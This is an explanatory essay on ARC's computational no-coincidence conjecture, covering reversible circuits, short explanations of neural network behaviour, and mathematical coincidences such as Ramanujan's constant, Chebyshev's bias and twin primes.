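# Does surprising behaviour in a neural network always have a short explanation?

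## The claim and the terms needed to state it

The no-coincidence principle is the informal idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, it happens for a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers named it. Since 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has been extending the idea to circuits built from logic gates and to neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems.

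The claim has two parts. First, a circuit or network with no special structure behaves as a simple default estimate predicts, and nothing about its behaviour needs explaining. Second, if a circuit or network departs from that estimate by far more than chance allows, some structure in it is responsible, and that structure has a short description.

*A computational no-coincidence principle*, the post in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a formal version of the claim in February 2025, gives the example of a circuit with 30 wires that flips every bit, turning each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0. If the input ends in ten zeros, the output ends in ten ones. A little over a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros, and the last ten bits of an output can form 1,024 patterns. Someone who knew only the number of wires, and treated every pattern as equally likely, would therefore expect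 about a thousand of those inputs to give outputs that also end in ten zeros. This is the default estimate, meaning what one predicts about an object when nobody has pointed out any structure in it. The true number is zero, and it is easy to see why, since each of the last ten wires passes through one flipping gate and nothing else. "Structure" means a feature of this kind, one that changes the default estimate and that a typical random circuit lacks.

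The claim is about whether a short explanation exists, which is separate from how easy it is to find. Suppose we take a circuit that flips every bit and add ten thousand gates in pairs that cancel each other. The diagram becomes much harder to read, but the circuit behaves as it did before. We can still explain its behaviour briefly by saying that the added gates cancel and the remaining ones flip every bit.

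The two halves of the claim overlap, because the first implies, by contraposition, that a large departure needs structure. The second adds that this structure has a short description. That is harder to believe, because a structure could take as long to describe as a full list of the circuit's outputs.

### Circuits and reversible gates

A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of gates joined by wires, where each wire carries a 0 or a 1. The usual gates are AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1; OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1; and NOT, which flips its single input. The size of a circuit is roughly its number of gates.

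An AND gate destroys information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate always gives different outputs for different inputs, so another gate can undo it. NOT is reversible, and so is the Toffoli gate, which has three wires and flips the third bit exactly when the first two are both 1. If the third wire is a spare that starts at 0, it ends up carrying the AND of the other two. *Two combinatorial MA-complete problems* (2020) explains that any ordinary circuit can be made reversible by adding spare wires that start at 0, and that the number of gates grows only in proportion to the original number. Applying the inverse gates in the opposite order runs the reversible circuit backwards.

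A reversible circuit therefore permutes its possible inputs, so every string appears exactly once among the outputs. This rules out trivial cases such as a circuit that always outputs 1.

### How short is short

In complexity theory, the study of how much work computational problems require, whether something counts as short depends on how fast its length grows with the problem size, n. A quantity is polynomial in n if it is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

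A circuit with 3n wires has 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. With 300 wires, that is about 10⁶⁰ inputs, more than any computer will ever check. A full table of the circuit's behaviour is too large to write out for the same reason. In ARC's formal version, an explanation is short if its length is polynomial in the size of the circuit. It may even be longer than the circuit, as long as its length does not grow exponentially, as the table's does.

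### Evidence for yes and evidence for no

Two small formulas show why the existence of short explanations is a serious question at all. In each, the letters stand for true or false. The first is

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

The whole formula is true when x is true, y is false and z is true, and anyone can confirm this in a few seconds by checking the three brackets. A formula that some choice of values makes true is called satisfiable, and those values are short evidence that it is. For large formulas, nobody knows a method that finds such values in polynomial time. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one in that either all of them have a polynomial-time method or none do, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Whether such a method exists is the P versus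 NP problem, which was still open in December 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that takes less than fully exponential time on formulas whose brackets have a bounded length. It refuted a well-known conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, but its running time is still far from polynomial, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

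The second formula is

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y).

No values of the two letters make the formula true. One can show this by trying all four combinations, but that method doubles in length with every added letter. This formula has a shorter argument, since the first two brackets force x to be true and the last two force it to be false. Does every unsatisfiable formula, however large, have a short argument showing that no values work?

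NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Is this formula satisfiable?" is in NP. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such evidence. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP, because a choice of values that makes the formula true shows that the answer is "no". If NP and coNP were equal, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short, quickly checkable proof of unsatisfiability. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ.

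Circuits show the same asymmetry. To prove that two reversible circuits differ, it is enough to find one input on which their outputs disagree. Proving that they agree on every input is as hard as any problem in coNP, according to *StoqMA meets distribution testing* (2020). The property of the bit-flipping circuit is also easier to refute than to prove in this sense, because one input can show that a circuit lacks it, while having it depends on 2²ⁿ inputs at once.

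### The verifier and its advice

A verifier is a fast algorithm that receives an object, here a circuit, together with a short text called the advice string, and accepts or rejects. The advice is the proposed explanation. For the first formula above it would be the three values, and for the prankster's circuit a list of the gates that cancel. The verifier checks that each pair in the list does cancel, then examines what is left. The definition places no limit on how the advice is produced, so a theorem that good advice exists may not help someone who has to find it.

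In a proof system, no advice may lead the verifier to accept a false statement. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has to make its conjecture weaker than this, because it shares the common view that NP and coNP differ. Given the right advice, ARC's verifier must accept every circuit that has the surprising property, and it must reject nearly all random circuits whatever the advice. It may wrongly accept other circuits. In the discussion beneath the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC describes this weaker requirement as detecting any structure that marks the circuit as non-random in a way that could produce the property. For example, the verifier might begin by counting the gates of each type, which would immediately reveal a circuit made only of NOT gates.

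### What it means to look random

The weaker requirement helps only if most random objects share some properties, which they do. ARC gives the example of a long string of random bits. Almost certainly, between 49.9% and 50.1% of the bits are zeros, and 0 and 1 never strictly alternate for a run as long as the square root of the string's length. For a hundred million bits, the limits of that percentage range are each twenty standard deviations from one half, where a standard deviation is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Neither statement is true of every string, because all strings are equally likely, including one made up of a hundred million zeros.

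An object looks random when it has the features that nearly all randomly drawn objects have. A randomly drawn circuit has its gates and wiring chosen at random, and a randomly drawn network has its weights chosen at random. An object can look random and still have structure. For example, the output of a good cipher passes every quick test for randomness, even though a short program and a key produced it.

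### Neural networks

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron, the input is a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer, and so on to the last. In symbols, a layer turns the list x into φ(Wx), where W is the table of weights and φ is the activation function. Without φ, all the layers together would be equivalent to multiplying the input by a single table of weights.

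The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program runs the network on examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. In a language model, the loss is low when the network gave a high probability to the word that actually came next.

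A digit-recognition network with random weights is right about one time in ten, no better than guessing. After training, it is right well over nine times in ten. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses this kind of gap as its central example of a surprising property, since a trained network has a far lower loss than a random one. Training explains how the network got its weights, but not which features of those weights lower the loss. ARC wants an explanation to identify those features. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, states the claim for networks in much the same terms as for circuits: if a network's behaviour lies many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks, there must be a structural reason.

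### Explanations that nobody may be able to read

*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 progress report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines an explanation as a text in some formal language, possibly as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a human reader. An algorithm uses the text to calculate, for instance, how often the network will produce a certain kind of output. ARC wants the explanation to be complete, whereas most research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, aims at a partial account that a person can follow. Finding an explanation of ARC's kind would therefore not guarantee that people understand the network.

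ARC's best guess is that an explanation of a language model's behaviour would include the regularities the network picked up from its training text, such as the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". A large model has absorbed an enormous number of these, so an explanation that lists them all could run to billions of entries. It would still be short by the standard of complexity theory, because a table of the network's response to every possible input would be far longer.

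If human researchers can't make sense of a network, that is therefore only weak evidence against the claim. Likewise, a proof of the claim would give little reassurance to anyone who hoped to read the explanation. ARC accepts this for safety reasons, because it does not think it safe to assume that humans will be able to understand the structures that matter most.

### Why ARC asks

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 to work on the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems safe and keep them in line with human goals. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, reports that ARC is known for being unusually theoretical, even among AI safety organisations. ARC plans to watch a network during training, record structure as it forms in the weights, turn the record into advice, and use the advice to estimate how often the network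 would do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the network to lower that estimate. The appeal is that they would not have to wait for a catastrophe to happen, even in a test run. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

If some dangerous behaviour had no explanation, the advice would omit it and the estimate could miss it. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) therefore states that every possible behaviour must be open to explanation for the approach to work in the worst case, and that a counterexample could be an obstacle. ARC calls its belief in the formal conjecture "at least partly load-bearing" for its confidence in the whole programme. Support for that belief is thin so far on the most important point, which is whether structure can be found and put to use. According to the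 2026 overview, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of this, and continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

Opinion outside ARC is divided, and ARC says many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. ARC says it would like to know if they are right. It might lose faith that networks are explainable in the sense it needs if the conjecture were refuted, and it might change its research direction. ARC makes an exception for refutations that exploit a mistake in the conjecture's wording and have nothing to do with whether explanations exist.

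## When a coincidence calls for an explanation

The claim about circuits and networks comes from the everyday judgement that some events are too neat to be chance. In 1989, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller defined a coincidence as a surprising combination of events that seem to belong together but have no apparent causal link. MathWorld's *Coincidence* reproduces this much-quoted definition. The definition leaves open what makes a combination surprising, and the answer is not that it is improbable.

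Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001) give an example using birthdays in *Randomness and Coincidences*. Meeting four people who were all born on 4 October is a much bigger coincidence than meeting four people born on 14 May, 8 July, 21 August and 25 December. Yet if every date is equally likely, the two lists have the same probability, about 1 in 17.7 billion.

The probability of a kind of event is a better guide to surprise than the probability of the exact outcome, since four matching birthdays are rare and four different ones are common. But a rarer kind of event isn't always more surprising. Four heads in four coin tosses has a probability of 6.25%. Fifteen heads and eight tails in 23 tosses has a lower probability, 5.8%, and nobody would remark on it.

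### Chance and its rivals

The philosopher Paul Horwich proposed a better answer in 1982. On Horwich's account, an improbable event is surprising only if it casts doubt on the assumptions that made it seem improbable. That can happen only when some rival set of assumptions, not too far-fetched to begin with, makes the event much more likely. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this into a calculation. For a coin that may be fair or may be a trick coin, it reads:

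odds on a trick after the tosses = odds on a trick before × (probability of the result with a trick coin ÷ probability of the result with a fair coin).

Suppose we think there is a one-in-a-million chance that a coin has two heads, and it then lands heads 100 times in a row. A fair coin does this with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, while a two-headed coin is certain to do it, so the run is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ times more likely with a two-headed coin. Multiplying this ratio by one in a million gives odds of about 10²⁴ to 1 that the coin has two heads.

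Now suppose the 100 tosses give a jumbled sequence that starts HHTHTTTH. A fair coin produces exactly this sequence with the same probability as 100 heads, 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A two-headed coin cannot produce it, but a coin rigged to give this very sequence would be certain to. Before the tosses, though, we had no more reason to suspect this rigging than rigging for any other sequence. If we put the chance of some such rigging at one in a million, we have to divide it equally among all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. The rigged coin makes this sequence 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as a fair coin does, which cancels the division, so the chance of rigging is still one in a million after the tosses. A hundred heads is different because it is one of the few results we could have named in advance as something a trickster might want.

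Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, use the same calculation to define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to what we currently believe, but not necessarily by enough to make us accept it. With our one-in-a-million suspicion, ten heads in a row is a coincidence. The ratio is 1,024, so the odds are still nearly a thousand to one that the coin is fair. At twenty heads the odds are about even. A hundred heads is no longer a coincidence, because the evidence for the alternative is overwhelming.

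Coincidences can lead to both discovery and superstition. In 1854 the physician John Snow noticed that cholera cases in Soho clustered tightly around a water pump on Broad Street. He already doubted the common view that bad air spread the disease, and the cluster strengthened his doubts. Ninety years later, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters and hitting the poorer parts of the city more often. After the war, R. D. Clarke of the Prudential Assurance Company divided 144 square miles of south London into small squares and counted the bombs that had fallen in each. The 537 bombs were distributed as they would be if they had fallen at random.

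Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude from their experiments that people judge the strength of coincidences accurately but find new causes too plausible to start with. On 11 September 2002, a New York lottery drew the numbers 9-1-1, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. One psychologist suggested to a newspaper that New Yorkers might have caused the result by all thinking of the same thing.

### Is there such a thing as calling for explanation?

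In *Calling for Explanation*, the philosopher Baras (2022) doubts that any fixed property separates facts that call for explanation from facts that don't. Part of the difficulty is that "call for explanation" can mean that we are curious about a fact, that we have no explanation for it, or that an explanation would be worth looking for. In *Introducing an idea*, a draft of the book's opening chapter, Baras sets these meanings aside for a stronger one, which is that we have reason to believe the fact has a special kind of explanation.

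When a coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, we expect a "special" explanation, meaning a single one that covers every toss. A jumbled sequence of a hundred tosses also has an explanation, since the coin's speed and position at each toss, together with the laws of mechanics, determine how it lands. But that explanation is made up of a hundred separate ones. Similarly, a table of a circuit's outputs lists each result separately, without giving a short account of why the circuit behaves as it does.

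Bhogal (2024), reviewing Baras's book *Calling for Explanation*, counts eleven accounts of the supposed property that Baras considers and rejects in a single chapter. Baras thinks we can manage without the property because Bayesian reasoning and past experience are usually enough. On his view, we have learned that simple patterns often come from natural constraints or human interference. Bhogal replies that every simple pattern of coin tosses Bhogal has seen was due to chance. The argument from experience may also be circular. If scientists decided which past patterns had a cause partly by asking how striking they were, the record of those decisions can't independently support the practice.

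Baras admits to having no full account of why we expect explanations in mathematics: "I don't really know what to say here." This gap matters for the no-coincidence principle, even though the principle requires no special property of strikingness, only a comparison between what happened and what chance would lead us to expect. Experience with coins and tricksters doesn't obviously carry over to numbers, which aren't the results of tosses.

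### Coincidences that could not have been otherwise

A coin could have landed the other way up, but a theorem could not have been false, and a given circuit could not have produced different outputs from the same inputs. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. If surprise requires improbability, as Horwich and several later philosophers held, then no logical truth should surprise anyone who follows the theory.

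Baras, in *How Can Necessary Facts Call for Explanation?*, answers with examples from mathematics, including one from the philosopher Marc Lange. Typing the three digits in any row, column or main diagonal of a calculator keypad forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321 from the bottom row. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37. If each had an independent 1 in 37 chance of being divisible, the probability that all sixteen would be is about 1 in 10²⁵.

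There is a short reason. The three digits are always evenly spaced, so we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. Adding up the six digits with their place values gives 1,221 × (91a + 10d), and 1,221 is 33 × 37.

Baras concludes that a fact can call for explanation without having a low probability. One could instead keep the link between calling for explanation and being improbable, and drop the assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical truth. The figure of 1 in 37 is then the default estimate a person would make before doing the algebra. A circuit's behaviour can be improbable in the same sense, even though its gates fully determine it.

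Lange (2010), in *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?*, argues that a necessary truth can also be a mere coincidence. Two mathematical facts may both follow from the same source and still have no common explanation. For example, the thirteenth digit of both π and e, the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), is 9. We can calculate both digits by arithmetic, but we can't learn anything about e from the calculation for π. According to 吳, in *數學中的巧合、聯繫與統一* ("Coincidence, connection and unity in mathematics"), the two numbers also agree at places 17, 18, 21 and 34. By chance we would expect three or four agreements in the first 34 places, so five is unremarkable. For Lange, such a match would not be a coincidence if both parts had a unified explanation, like the one that covers all sixteen keypad numbers.

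### Two numbers that are nearly whole

Some famous near misses put these ideas to the test. The title of Mayo (2022), in *The Coincidence that Wasn't*, refers to this one:

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

The number is less than a trillionth away from a whole number. It has the name Ramanujan's constant, after the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, and the EPFL entry on it traces its closeness to a whole number to the fact that 163 is a Heegner number. There are nine Heegner numbers. They are the values of d for which a certain number system built on √−d allows only one way of factoring each number into primes. For such a d, a function that number theorists call the j-function takes a whole-number value at a point that depends on d. For 163 this value is −640,320³. One can also write the j-function as an infinite sum, and setting the two equal gives

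e^(π√163) = 640,320³ + 744 − 196,884 ÷ e^(π√163) + much smaller terms.

The first two terms on the right are whole numbers, and the next is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹³, which is the observed gap. The same reasoning applies to the Heegner numbers 43 and 67, with 960³ and 5,280³ in place of 640,320³, so e^(π√43) and e^(π√67) should also fall just short of whole numbers. They do, with values of 884,736,743.9998 and 147,197,952,743.9999987.

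The case of e^π − π, which is 19.9991 to four decimal places, is less clear. ProofWiki's *Gelfond's Constant minus Pi* calls it "nothing more than an amusing coincidence", and contributors to OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, wrote that nobody had explained it. The fan site explain xkcd, in *217*, its page on a web comic that uses the number for a joke, dates an explanation to September 2023. But dfoiler had posted some of the background in *Today I Learned* in May 2021.

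The explanation uses the function Θ(t), the sum of e^(−πn²t) over all whole numbers n, positive, negative and zero. This function has a symmetry: Θ(t) equals Θ(1/t) divided by √t. Differentiating both sides at t = 1 and rearranging gives

(8π − 2)e^(−π) + (32π − 2)e^(−4π) + … = 1.

The terms shrink so fast that the first one accounts for nearly the whole sum. Therefore e^π is close to 8π − 2, and e^π − π is close to 7π − 2, which is close to 20 because π is close to 22/7.

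The value of e^π is 0.00795 above 8π − 2, while 7π is 0.00885 below 22. These two errors nearly cancel, so e^π − π misses 20 by only 0.0009. The symmetry of Θ explains why e^π is close to 8π − 2, but not why 7π is close to 22 or why the errors cancel so well, so some of the coincidence is still luck.

### Counting the candidates

The 762nd to 767th decimals of π are all nines. If the digits behave like random ones, as most mathematicians believe, a given block of six has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of turning up that early. But six zeros or 123456 would have been just as striking. Suppose a hundred different blocks would have caught someone's eye, and people have searched the digits of ten famous constants. That makes a thousand opportunities for a 1 in 1,300 event, so we should expect about 0.8 finds. Diaconis and Mosteller wrote, "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely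 to happen." A writer for Macmillan Learning quotes the line after finding their own birth date 50,841,600 places into π.

*The Math of Suspicious Coincidences* applies similar reasoning to the Great Pyramid, whose latitude matches the first digits of the speed of light in metres per second. The probability of this match is about 1 in 100,000. But 50 prominent places and 25 prominent numbers make 1,250 possible pairs, which raises the chance of some match to about 1 in 80. Allowing for longitudes and other units raises it further.

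Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, proposed a way to decide how many candidates to count when nobody kept a record of the search. He was replying to a critic in the comments on the center's post about the conjecture. The critic had argued that only mathematical taste can separate facts that need a reason from arbitrary ones, such as the fact that some simple program stops after exactly 100 steps. Hilton suggested measuring the complexity of the statement instead. A bit is a single yes-or-no choice, so n bits can pick out any one of 2ⁿ statements. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should occur 1% of the time. Then about ten of the 1,024 possibilities will occur by chance, and none of them needs a reason. Under Hilton's rule, a coincidence that takes n bits to specify needs a reason only if its probability is far below 2⁻ⁿ.

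The rule works because the expected number of chance successes is 2ⁿ times the probability of each. There are about a million 20-bit statements. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, we should expect about one success. If each has a chance of 2⁻⁵⁰, we should expect about a billionth of a success, so finding one would call for an explanation even if someone had checked all million statements. The rule therefore allows for the largest possible search among statements of that length.

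It also fits the Bayesian calculation, if we assign a prior probability of about 2⁻ⁿ to an explanation that takes n bits to state. "All heads" takes only a few bits, so a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ far outweighs its low prior. Spelling out a jumbled sequence takes 100 bits, so its prior of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ cancels the same ratio.

Formulas make a good test because people can search through so many of them. *Seemingly Remarkable Mathematical Coincidences Are Easy to Generate* (Press, 2009) lists several fake equations, including π = (12 ÷ ln 889)² + e⁻⁴, where ln is the natural logarithm. The two sides differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. For a rough count, we can use an alphabet of twenty symbols (the ten digits, e, π and the usual operations) and ignore brackets, so each symbol carries about 4.3 bits. We can also treat a formula's value as equally likely to fall anywhere within a unit interval around the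 target.

| Near miss | Symbols in the formula | Strings of that length | Chance of a match this close | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^π − π and 20 | 5 | 3.2 million | 1 in 560 | about 5,800 |
| (12 ÷ ln 889)² + e⁻⁴ and π | 14 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 650 |
| e^(π√163) and a whole number | 7 | 1.3 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | about 0.002 |

Most of these strings are nonsense, so the true numbers of matches are lower. Even if only one string in a hundred is a proper formula, we should still expect several matches as good as Press's by chance. Ramanujan's constant is the only one of the three that we should not expect to find by chance.

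The margin there is not very large, and it depends on the notation. Writing out the multiplication sign between π and √163 adds a symbol and raises the expected number of matches to about 0.04. This is a good reason to require coincidences far less likely than 2⁻ⁿ. Including the near misses for 43 and 67 lowers the expected number below one in a million, even after accounting for the extra digits.

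The rule works in one direction only, because a coincidence that chance could easily have produced may still have an explanation. For example, e^π − π needs no explanation by this count, but it has a partial one.

ARC chose the surprising property in its conjecture to pass this test by a huge margin. A reversible circuit with 300 wires and a million gates, each acting on three wires, can be specified in about 40 million bits. By the default estimate, the probability that such a circuit has the property is roughly 1 in 2 raised to the power 10³⁰, so we shouldn't expect even one of these circuits to have it by chance.

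## Gowers's principle and reasons that are not proofs

A number is normal if every block of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would among random digits. Each digit makes up a tenth of the expansion in the long run, each pair a hundredth, and so on. Mathematicians are almost certain that π is normal but are nowhere near a proof. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, points out that nobody had even ruled out that π contains only 0s and 1s from some point on.

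Gowers believes π is normal anyway, because a bias would need a cause, and almost every cause he can imagine would make the bias clear within the first million digits. Computers had by then calculated 62.8 trillion digits without any sign of a pattern.

Gowers finds the second step slightly less convincing than the first, because some patterns with natural causes last a long time and then stop. The run of nines in Ramanujan's constant, for example, ends after twelve decimals. But a bias in π would have to start only after trillions of digits. It is hard to picture what could cause that, especially as decimal digits depend on the number ten, which has no obvious connection with π.

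The first step is the no-coincidence principle, which the Alignment Research Center illustrates with an imaginary case. If 3s made up 11% of the digits of π, we would expect someone to be able to give a reason that made the excess unsurprising, even if it wasn't a proof. Gowers adds that bigger coincidences are, on average, easier to explain. If π had only finitely many 7s, the cause ought to be fairly easy to find, so the failure to find one is good evidence that no such cause exists.

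Gowers credits a similar idea to the number theorist Don Zagier, who argued that many problems in number theory are hard because solving them means proving that the expected thing happens. In such cases, there may be no reason why it happens.

### What counts as a reason

π is either normal or it isn't, so it seems odd to call its normality "almost certain". Gowers suggests that such judgements are really about arguments. To say that π is almost certainly normal is to say that arguments of the kind needed to show otherwise very rarely exist.

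Gowers took five digits of 2¹²⁰⁰, starting at the 201st, and added them to a million, which gave 1,006,441. About 7% of numbers of this size are prime, so 7% was a sensible probability that this one was prime before anyone checked, even though the answer was already determined. It turned out to be prime. If Gowers had used the last five digits instead, the sum would have been even and therefore not prime, so 7% would have been a bad estimate.

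The remark about even numbers counts as a reason here because it changes what we should expect. It also amounts to a proof, but a reason can raise an estimate from 7% to 14%, or make a surprising excess look natural, without proving anything.

### Convincing and perhaps unprovable

Some statements may be impossible to prove because there is no reason for them to be true. The mathematician John Conway gave an example that needs only simple arithmetic. His rule multiplies an even whole number by 3/2, and multiplies an odd one by 3/4 and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 8, gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34, 51 and so on. Every number comes from exactly one number, so we can also run the rule backwards from 8, which gives 11, 15, 10, 13, 17 and so on.

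Conway (2013), in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, calls it "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious", that the sequence never returns to 8. We should expect it to grow, because large numbers are even about half the time. Two moves therefore multiply a number by about 3/2 × 3/4 = 9/8 on average, and twelve moves roughly double it. Conway also followed the sequence in both directions until the numbers passed 10⁴⁰⁰, and later 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

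Suppose each number in the sequence is equally likely to be even or odd, whatever came before. Each move then multiplies the number's reciprocal by 2/3 or 4/3 with equal probability, so on average the reciprocal stays the same. The chance that it ever grows a millionfold is therefore at most one in a million. By the same reasoning, a sequence that has reached 10⁴⁰⁰ has at most about a 1 in 10³⁹⁹ chance of ever returning to 8.

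Conway was a little worried by a stretch of the sequence through 82 in which the numbers shrink by a factor of 76,000 over 227 moves, when they should have grown about 500,000-fold. But the chance of such a fall from a given starting point is up to 1 in 76,000, and Conway's graph follows six sequences for 20,000 moves in each direction, which gives 240,000 starting points. A fall of this size somewhere isn't surprising.

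Conway nevertheless expects that no proof exists that the sequence through 8 never returns. Some enormous number reached by going forwards might happen to equal one reached by going backwards. This is overwhelmingly unlikely, but nothing in the arithmetic seems to rule it out. Conway did prove that a more complicated game of the same type, with 24 rules instead of three, has starting numbers from which it never stops, although no proof can show that it never stops. For the sequence through 8, his only argument is that there is no reason why a proof should exist, and he suspects that this unprovability can't be proved either.

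This is not a counterexample to Gowers's principle, which allows any number of truths to hold for no reason as long as they are unsurprising. A return to 8 would be an outrageous coincidence, but the default estimate predicts endless growth, so that growth needs no explanation.

### Counting twin primes

Number theory offers better tests, because mathematicians can compare default estimates with exact counts. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses them to introduce a form of reasoning that the mathematician Terence Tao had called the "basic heuristic".

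A random number up to N is prime with a probability of roughly 1/ln N, and the same is true of the number two above it. If we know nothing about how the two events are related, we multiply the probabilities to get 1/(ln N)², which gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. This step uses the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as uncorrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

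One reason here is that if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Another is divisibility by 3, which lowers that chance. If x and x + 2 were independent, 3 would divide neither of them with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But this happens only when x leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. For 5 the factor is 15/16, and it approaches 1 for larger primes. The product of all the factors, including the 2, is about 1.32.

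Applied number by number up to a billion, the corrected estimate predicts 3,425,308 twin prime pairs, close to the true count of 3,424,506. Without the correction, the prediction would have been about 2.6 million. Divisibility by small primes is therefore the reason the true count exceeds the crude estimate.

Mathematicians have not proved the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 186. The record had been 246 until a few days earlier.

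The same method can also fail completely. Applied to pairs x and x + 1, the presumption of independence again gives N/(ln N)² prime pairs, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one number in every such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair in which both numbers are prime. Christiano and colleagues stress that the estimated probability accounts only for bad luck, not for a correlation that nobody has noticed.

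### Three long leads

In three well-known cases, one side of a comparison stays ahead for far longer than chance would suggest. The squares cause this in much the same way in all three.

In 1853 the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes of the form 4k + 3, such as 3, 7 and 11, tend to outnumber primes of the form 4k + 1, such as 5, 13 and 17. By default we would expect an even split, with the lead changing hands often. Yet the 4k + 1 primes first take the lead at 26,861 and soon lose it again.

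This happens because the quantity that tends to balance between the two groups includes powers of primes as well as the primes themselves. It counts each prime as 1, each square of a prime as a half, each cube as a third, and so on. The square of an odd prime always has the form 4k + 1 (9, 25, 49), so balance requires fewer primes in that group. On average, it should have fewer primes than the other group by about half the number of primes up to √x.

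The second case compares the number of primes up to x, written π(x), with an estimate called li(x), which adds up the density 1/ln t over all t up to x. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* reports that the estimate is too high at every point up to 10¹⁹. For instance, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is 130 too high.

Squares explain this too, because li(x) estimates a count in which each square of a prime counts as half. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, so squares up to a million account for 84 of the 130. Even so, John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the lead between π(x) and li(x) changes infinitely often. Later calculations established that π(x) is ahead somewhere near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, though it may first take the lead earlier.

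The third case is a conjecture that George Pólya made in 1919 about how many prime factors each whole number has, counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He conjectured that, among the numbers up to any limit of 2 or more, those with an even count never outnumber those with an odd count. Minoru Tanaka showed in 1980 that this first fails at 906,150,257. If a coin toss decided whether each count was odd or even, the chance of the even counts not taking the lead for so long would be about 1 in 38,000.

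Here the explanation covers both the long lead and its end. The difference between the two totals is the sum of a steady part and waves of varying length. The steady part comes from the perfect squares and favours odd by about 0.685√x. At 906 million it is about 20,600, and the waves briefly add up to more than that in the other direction.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

The waves in all three cases come from the zeros of certain functions. For Pólya's conjecture and for li(x), the function is the Riemann zeta function, which is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is large enough. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from those at the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2. A zero's real part determines how fast its wave grows, and its imaginary part determines the wave's frequency. If the hypothesis holds, no individual wave grows faster than about √x.

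Chebyshev's bias depends on a related function. As Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, this function multiplies the zeta function's term for each whole number n by +1 if n leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, −1 if it leaves remainder 3, and 0 if it is even. It is one of the Dirichlet L-functions, and the generalised Riemann hypothesis extends the Riemann hypothesis to their zeros. This matters because the bias grows no faster than √x, so a single zero with a real part larger than 1/2 would produce a wave that eventually swamped it.

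In its 2025 post on the no-coincidence principle, ARC noted that mathematicians understood why Chebyshev's bias occurs but could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. The known proof, by Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak in 1994, assumes the generalised Riemann hypothesis and that the frequencies of the waves are linearly independent. Linear independence means that no combination of the frequencies with whole-number coefficients adds up to zero unless all the coefficients are zero.

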